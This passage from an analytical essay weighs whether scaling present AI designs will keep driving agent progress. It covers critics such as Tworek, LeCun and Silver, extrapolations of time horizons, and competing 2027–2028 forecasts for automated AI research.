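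Better models in simple scaffolds also outperform weaker models in elaborate ones. In Dan and colleagues' main results, Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% in Codex and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 93.2% in Claude Code. The gap between the first two may be due to chance, but the elaborate scaffolds gave no decisive advantage. Liu and Han came close to running the experiment needed to test Marcus's claim when they removed parts of Claude Code, and the score barely changed.

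Marcus could answer that the scaffold contributes earlier, during training. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic trains Claude inside Claude Code and adjusts each to suit the other, which outsiders could not easily copy. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on the records of one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. A model might therefore have gained some of its skill from a scaffold it no longer needs, and swapping scaffolds after training would not reveal this. But the scaffold would then be part of the practice environment for reinforcement learning, where most of the compute goes into the model's attempts.

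*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that a shell, a file tool and a file of notes bring most of the gain in completed tasks, and that further work on the software mainly improves safety and ease of use. Benchmarks run agents unattended in disposable containers, so a permission check that stops an agent from deleting someone's files doesn't raise the agent's score.

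## Will scaling present designs be enough, and what follows for forecasts?

Scaling could explain most of the gains in AI agents so far and still stop producing them, because laboratories can do some kinds of scaling cheaply only once, such as the early growth of reinforcement learning (RL). A new network architecture may also be necessary for the next stage, even if it has contributed little until now. Results from 2026 give little sign that present designs have reached their limits, but forecasts for 2027 differ widely, mainly because forecasters disagree about how long the recent speed-up will last.

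### What present designs may lack

Most critics of scaling accept that it works. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several who have left large AI companies because they think more compute won't supply what present designs lack.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the most general argument. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He argues that training is already so large that making it larger won't transform the results. The 2026 loss curves count against a simple reading of this, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times faster than before and the company has not attributed this to a new kind of network. But if METR is right, Anthropic doubled its pace by finding improvements faster while its training compute grew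 at the usual rate. That looks much like the research Sutskever describes, with AI systems helping to do it.

When Jerry Tworek was at OpenAI, he believed that large-scale RL was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, might arrive in 2025. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), he has since changed his mind and co-founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who was one of the leaders of pretraining for Google's Gemini models.

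Tworek complains that a model stops learning when its developer releases it. A laboratory chooses tasks, trains the model on them, tests it on similar ones and sees the scores rise. Users then bring vaguer problems in new combinations. When the model fails, it learns from those failures only if people collect them, turn them into data and train it again.

Present models can adapt after release in two ways, and Tworek thinks both fall short. Users can put new information in the prompt, but it is gone once the scaffold compacts the history or the session ends. Developers can keep training the models on new data, but this takes a lot of data and can destroy older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Tworek wants a network with a learning procedure built into its architecture, so that a little experience can produce a lasting change. He doubts that RL alone can provide this, because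 although people learn to kick a ball by trial and error, they may learn mathematics by reading, comparing ideas and thinking, with no outside reward.

Recent data support Tworek's claim that laboratory scores overstate ability at real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with the time horizons implied by the same models' Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models may have had too little RL on messy work, so this gap doesn't show that they need continual learning. OpenAI's agents also doubled their success rate on two- to four-hour tasks between March and October, without any known ability to learn after release.

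A very long prompt might do part of the job. Suppose a person takes in 40,000 tokens of reading and thinking a day. That comes to 1.2 million tokens in a month, slightly more than the largest windows mentioned so far, and 44 million in three years. At Dubach's estimate of 320 GB per million tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model, three years would need a cache of about 14 terabytes. Compression as strong as DeepSeek-V4's, which keeps about 2% of the usual cache, would cut that to roughly 300 GB. So memory may not be the obstacle, but storing three years of text doesn't mean a model has learned from it. Kimi K3 did no better on difficult web searches with its full million-token window than with a summarised history.

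Anil himself objects to the model's limited depth. A token passes through at most about a hundred layers before the model has to produce an output, and he regards the chain of thought as a patch that adds computation by writing one token after another. Large laboratories may already be working on this. If OpenAI used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, it did so by modifying a transformer. Core Automation doesn't plan to abandon the transformer entirely either.

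Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the problem lies in what models learn to predict. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) compresses its observations into an abstract state that omits unnecessary detail, and makes predictions about that state instead of the next token. He wants to use it to build a world model, which an agent could use to simulate the results of an action before taking it. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, moved previously unseen objects on command. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion.

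His argument assumes that predicting tokens teaches a model too little about cause and effect, and the evidence from experiments is mixed. Researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. Another team trained transformers to predict driving directions in New York City almost perfectly, but the map the networks had learned was full of nonsensical routes.

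GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with LeCun's premise. The benchmark's games are unfamiliar, so a model has to discover what its actions do, and Astra scored 62.7% even in the standard scaffold. LeCun's case is stronger in the physical world, which is larger and messier than these games. Transformer notes that language models have been trained on countless books about driving and still can't drive a car. But world models are at an early stage too, and Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds them, calls today's general-purpose ones "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". LeCun's alternative also depends on scaling, because world models will need far more data to improve, and first-person video of everyday tasks is much harder to collect than text.

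David Silver, who led DeepMind's RL research until 2026, has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. He wants models to learn entirely from their own experience, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did. It learned chess without studying human games and then beat the leading chess program. A chess game always ends in a result that a program can learn from, whereas RL on agent tasks has needed to start with a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes. Ineffable has no product yet, so its approach remains untested on agent tasks.

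Yuan Cao, co-founder of Unreasonable Labs, argues that language models only recombine what they have stored, and that new ideas require a symbolic system alongside them. The company says its platform designed a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet patterned on a butterfly's wing. A reporter at Transformer and her editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got a similar design. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is better evidence against Cao's claim, because there was no existing solution for a model to store, though he could reply that the proof recombined known methods.

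Pathway is building a replacement for the transformer. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, says in *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026) that transformers handle time poorly and are badly suited to learning from experience. Pathway's model has 150 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 19,000 times as many. Any advantage Pathway's model has at that size could grow with scale, as the transformer's lead over the LSTM did, or vanish, as the advantage of MiniMax's early hybrid attention did.

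### New ideas inside the scaling programme

Large laboratories can pursue both scaling and new designs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures. These companies also have an advantage over start-ups, because some designs show their full value only in very large training runs, which few other organisations can afford.

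Past forecasts underestimated this flow of ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews forecasts by Cotra and Davidson, which predicted advanced AI from the growth of compute. Both came close on how much companies would spend and how far the price of compute would fall, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. With training compute growing 3.6-fold a year, effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows 4.7-fold a year under their assumption and 10.8-fold at the actual rate. A millionfold increase would take nine years at the lower rate and just under six at the higher one.

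These improvements came from better designs, data and training methods while laboratories were scaling up. So the record supports the idea that ordinary scaling brings new designs with it, but it can't show whether new ideas would keep coming if compute stopped growing.

### One time horizon at two speeds

A small change in the growth rate moves a forecast a long way. If an agent's time horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

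h = h₀ × 2^(t / d)

METR's lower estimate of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, the long-run rate METR reported in 2025, it grows about 3.3-fold in a year. If it doubles every 3.5 months, which is close to the recent rate, it grows about 10.8-fold. The middle row below shows the result if the fast rate lasts six months and then the slow one returns.

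| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months throughout | 39 hours | 129 hours |
| 3.5 months for half a year, then 7 | 71 hours | 234 hours |
| 3.5 months throughout | 129 hours | about 1,390 hours |

The two-year figures range from about three to 35 weeks of work, at 40 hours a week. An agent would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in spring 2028 at the slow rate and in March 2027 at the fast rate. Starting from METR's higher estimate of 14.5 hours brings those dates forward by only two months and one month, respectively, so the doubling time matters much more than the starting point.

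These are horizons on benchmark tasks. Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark tasks and real work at OpenAI. If that gap also held at 50% success and stayed constant, agents would reach the same horizon on real work 35 months later at the slow rate, or 18 months later at the fast one. Naam thinks the gap is widening.

Extrapolation has a mixed record. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked straight-line forecasts in 2025, but a note added in 2026 reads, "It looks like I was wrong!" On the other hand, early progress was slower than predicted in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%.

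### One push or a lasting change

The middle row of the table follows a scenario that Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, described in 2025. He thought the time horizon might be growing faster because RL compute was catching up with pretraining compute. Once it caught up, RL compute could grow only as fast as total compute, and the horizon would return to its old growth rate, less than a year ahead of the old trend. In the table, the six fast months leave agents permanently six months ahead of the slow trend. If the fast rate lasted, they would pull another month ahead every month.

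Nesov also doubted that total compute could keep growing at the same pace. He estimated that staying on trend would require a single company to have a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus by 2028, costing about $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings. In 2025 he saw too little planning for such campuses to be confident that the trend would continue after 2026.

He thought RL had almost caught up by mid-2025. If that catch-up had been the only cause of the speed-up, progress should have slowed by 2026, but OpenAI's ECI scores kept rising at about the same rate and Anthropic's rose faster. But a second one-time push may have replaced the first, because OpenAI returned to pretraining in 2026 and may have been working through a backlog of improvements. A series of such pushes is hard to distinguish from lasting acceleration until laboratories run out of them.

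Toby Ord expects scaling present designs to fall short. In *the scaling series discussion thread with toby ord*, he guessed that compute scaling would be "maybe half as big a deal" from then on. He expected only a little slowing in 2026, because RL compute could grow roughly tenfold before it matched pretraining, and laboratories could afford about ten times more after that. He expected appreciable slowing in 2027 or later. He also warned that a slowdown may not show up in benchmarks, because he thinks RL mostly improves the skills that laboratories train. The continued gains of 2026 don't refute his forecast, but the return of pretraining does weaken it.

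Effective compute would keep growing even without a new way to scale. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that algorithms would still multiply it by about 3 a year and better hardware by 1.4, for a combined 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. If the time horizon grew in proportion to effective compute, a 12-hour horizon would reach about 50 hours in a year, compared with 129 at the recent rate of effective-compute growth. The 50-hour figure is only a little above the slow trend in the table.

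The estimate assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate when spending levels off. They will improve more slowly if many of the advances work only at ever larger scales. Forethought calculated that algorithmic efficiency would have doubled every 13 months, instead of every 7, if training runs had never grown. Slowing a 3-fold yearly gain by the same proportion leaves about 1.8-fold. Including hardware gains, effective compute would then grow about 2.5-fold a year, and the 12-hour horizon would reach only 30 hours.

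A breakthrough would bring the forecast dates forward. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, guessed that each year brought about an 8% chance of an idea that would lead to superhuman programmers within a year or two, once laboratories had scaled it up and refined it. His examples included continual learning and "neuralese", reasoning that happens inside the network instead of in written text. At a constant 8% a year, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 22% over three years and 34% over five. The guess is rough, and it is hard to say what would count as a breakthrough. The recurrent depth reported in GPT-6 Astra is a limited step towards neuralese, and it may be worth no more than several months of ordinary compute growth.

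### How forecasters treat the dispute now

In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* argued that most ways of fully automating AI research before 2028 would involve a large, trend-breaking breakthrough. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, was forecasting something close to that without assuming such a breakthrough.

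The AI Futures Project had been moving its forecast dates earlier all year. It tracks the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simple model based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

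months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is present uplift, U is the uplift at which AI could replace the engineers, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's values (u = 2, U = 20, d = 5) give 21 months, or May 2028. A d of 3.5 gives November 2027, and a d of 7 gives early 2029. The three forecasters' overall medians that month, which combined several methods, were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

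METR's report on Anthropic then surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who read it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as showing that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

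Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One of them extends the recent rate of improvement in research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, and still gives a date in the second half of 2027 while assuming no further acceleration. The full model, which includes feedback from AI to research, has a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's figure, and a later median when they also require a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. All these dates assume that the recent pace holds. If that pace came from a temporary push, even the method without feedback would give too early a date.

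The methods in the November update have no separate term for new architectures, which count only as part of general progress in algorithms. The August version added the constraint that a laboratory has to train a new model before it can benefit from better software methods. This makes a sudden takeoff less likely, whether the improvement is an architecture or an optimizer.

Davidson comes closer to modelling design and scale together. He describes a loop in which more capable models add research labour, which in turn produces more capable models. METR's findings led him to expect full automation of AI research much sooner. He is less certain that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If many new algorithms appear only at new scales, research could slow sharply once training compute stops growing. METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks counts against such a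 slowdown, but Davidson still considers it possible.

Davidson also thinks part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as it did when RL started to work. That would have raised the return on research effort, but it does not mean another improvement as useful as RL will follow.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the AI Futures Project gives AI's help too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute, the chips that researchers use to test ideas. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth of experimental compute would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold with no extra help from AI. If this is right, a good part of Anthropic's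 acceleration comes from scaling experimental compute, and that part will last only as long as the company can keep adding chips for experiments.

Tadepalli also doubts the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. He calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would raise overall progress by only 10–12%. He thinks the true effect is probably larger, but not by that much.

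His other evidence is that Google DeepMind's new Gemini models have caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on public benchmarks, although DeepMind was thought to have weaker models to help its researchers. But METR's report covers one company, and a rival can catch up for many other reasons, including more chips.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift forecast dates dramatically. Ord expects compute to start providing noticeably less of a boost in 2027, the year the AI Futures Project expects AI to overtake the best human researchers.
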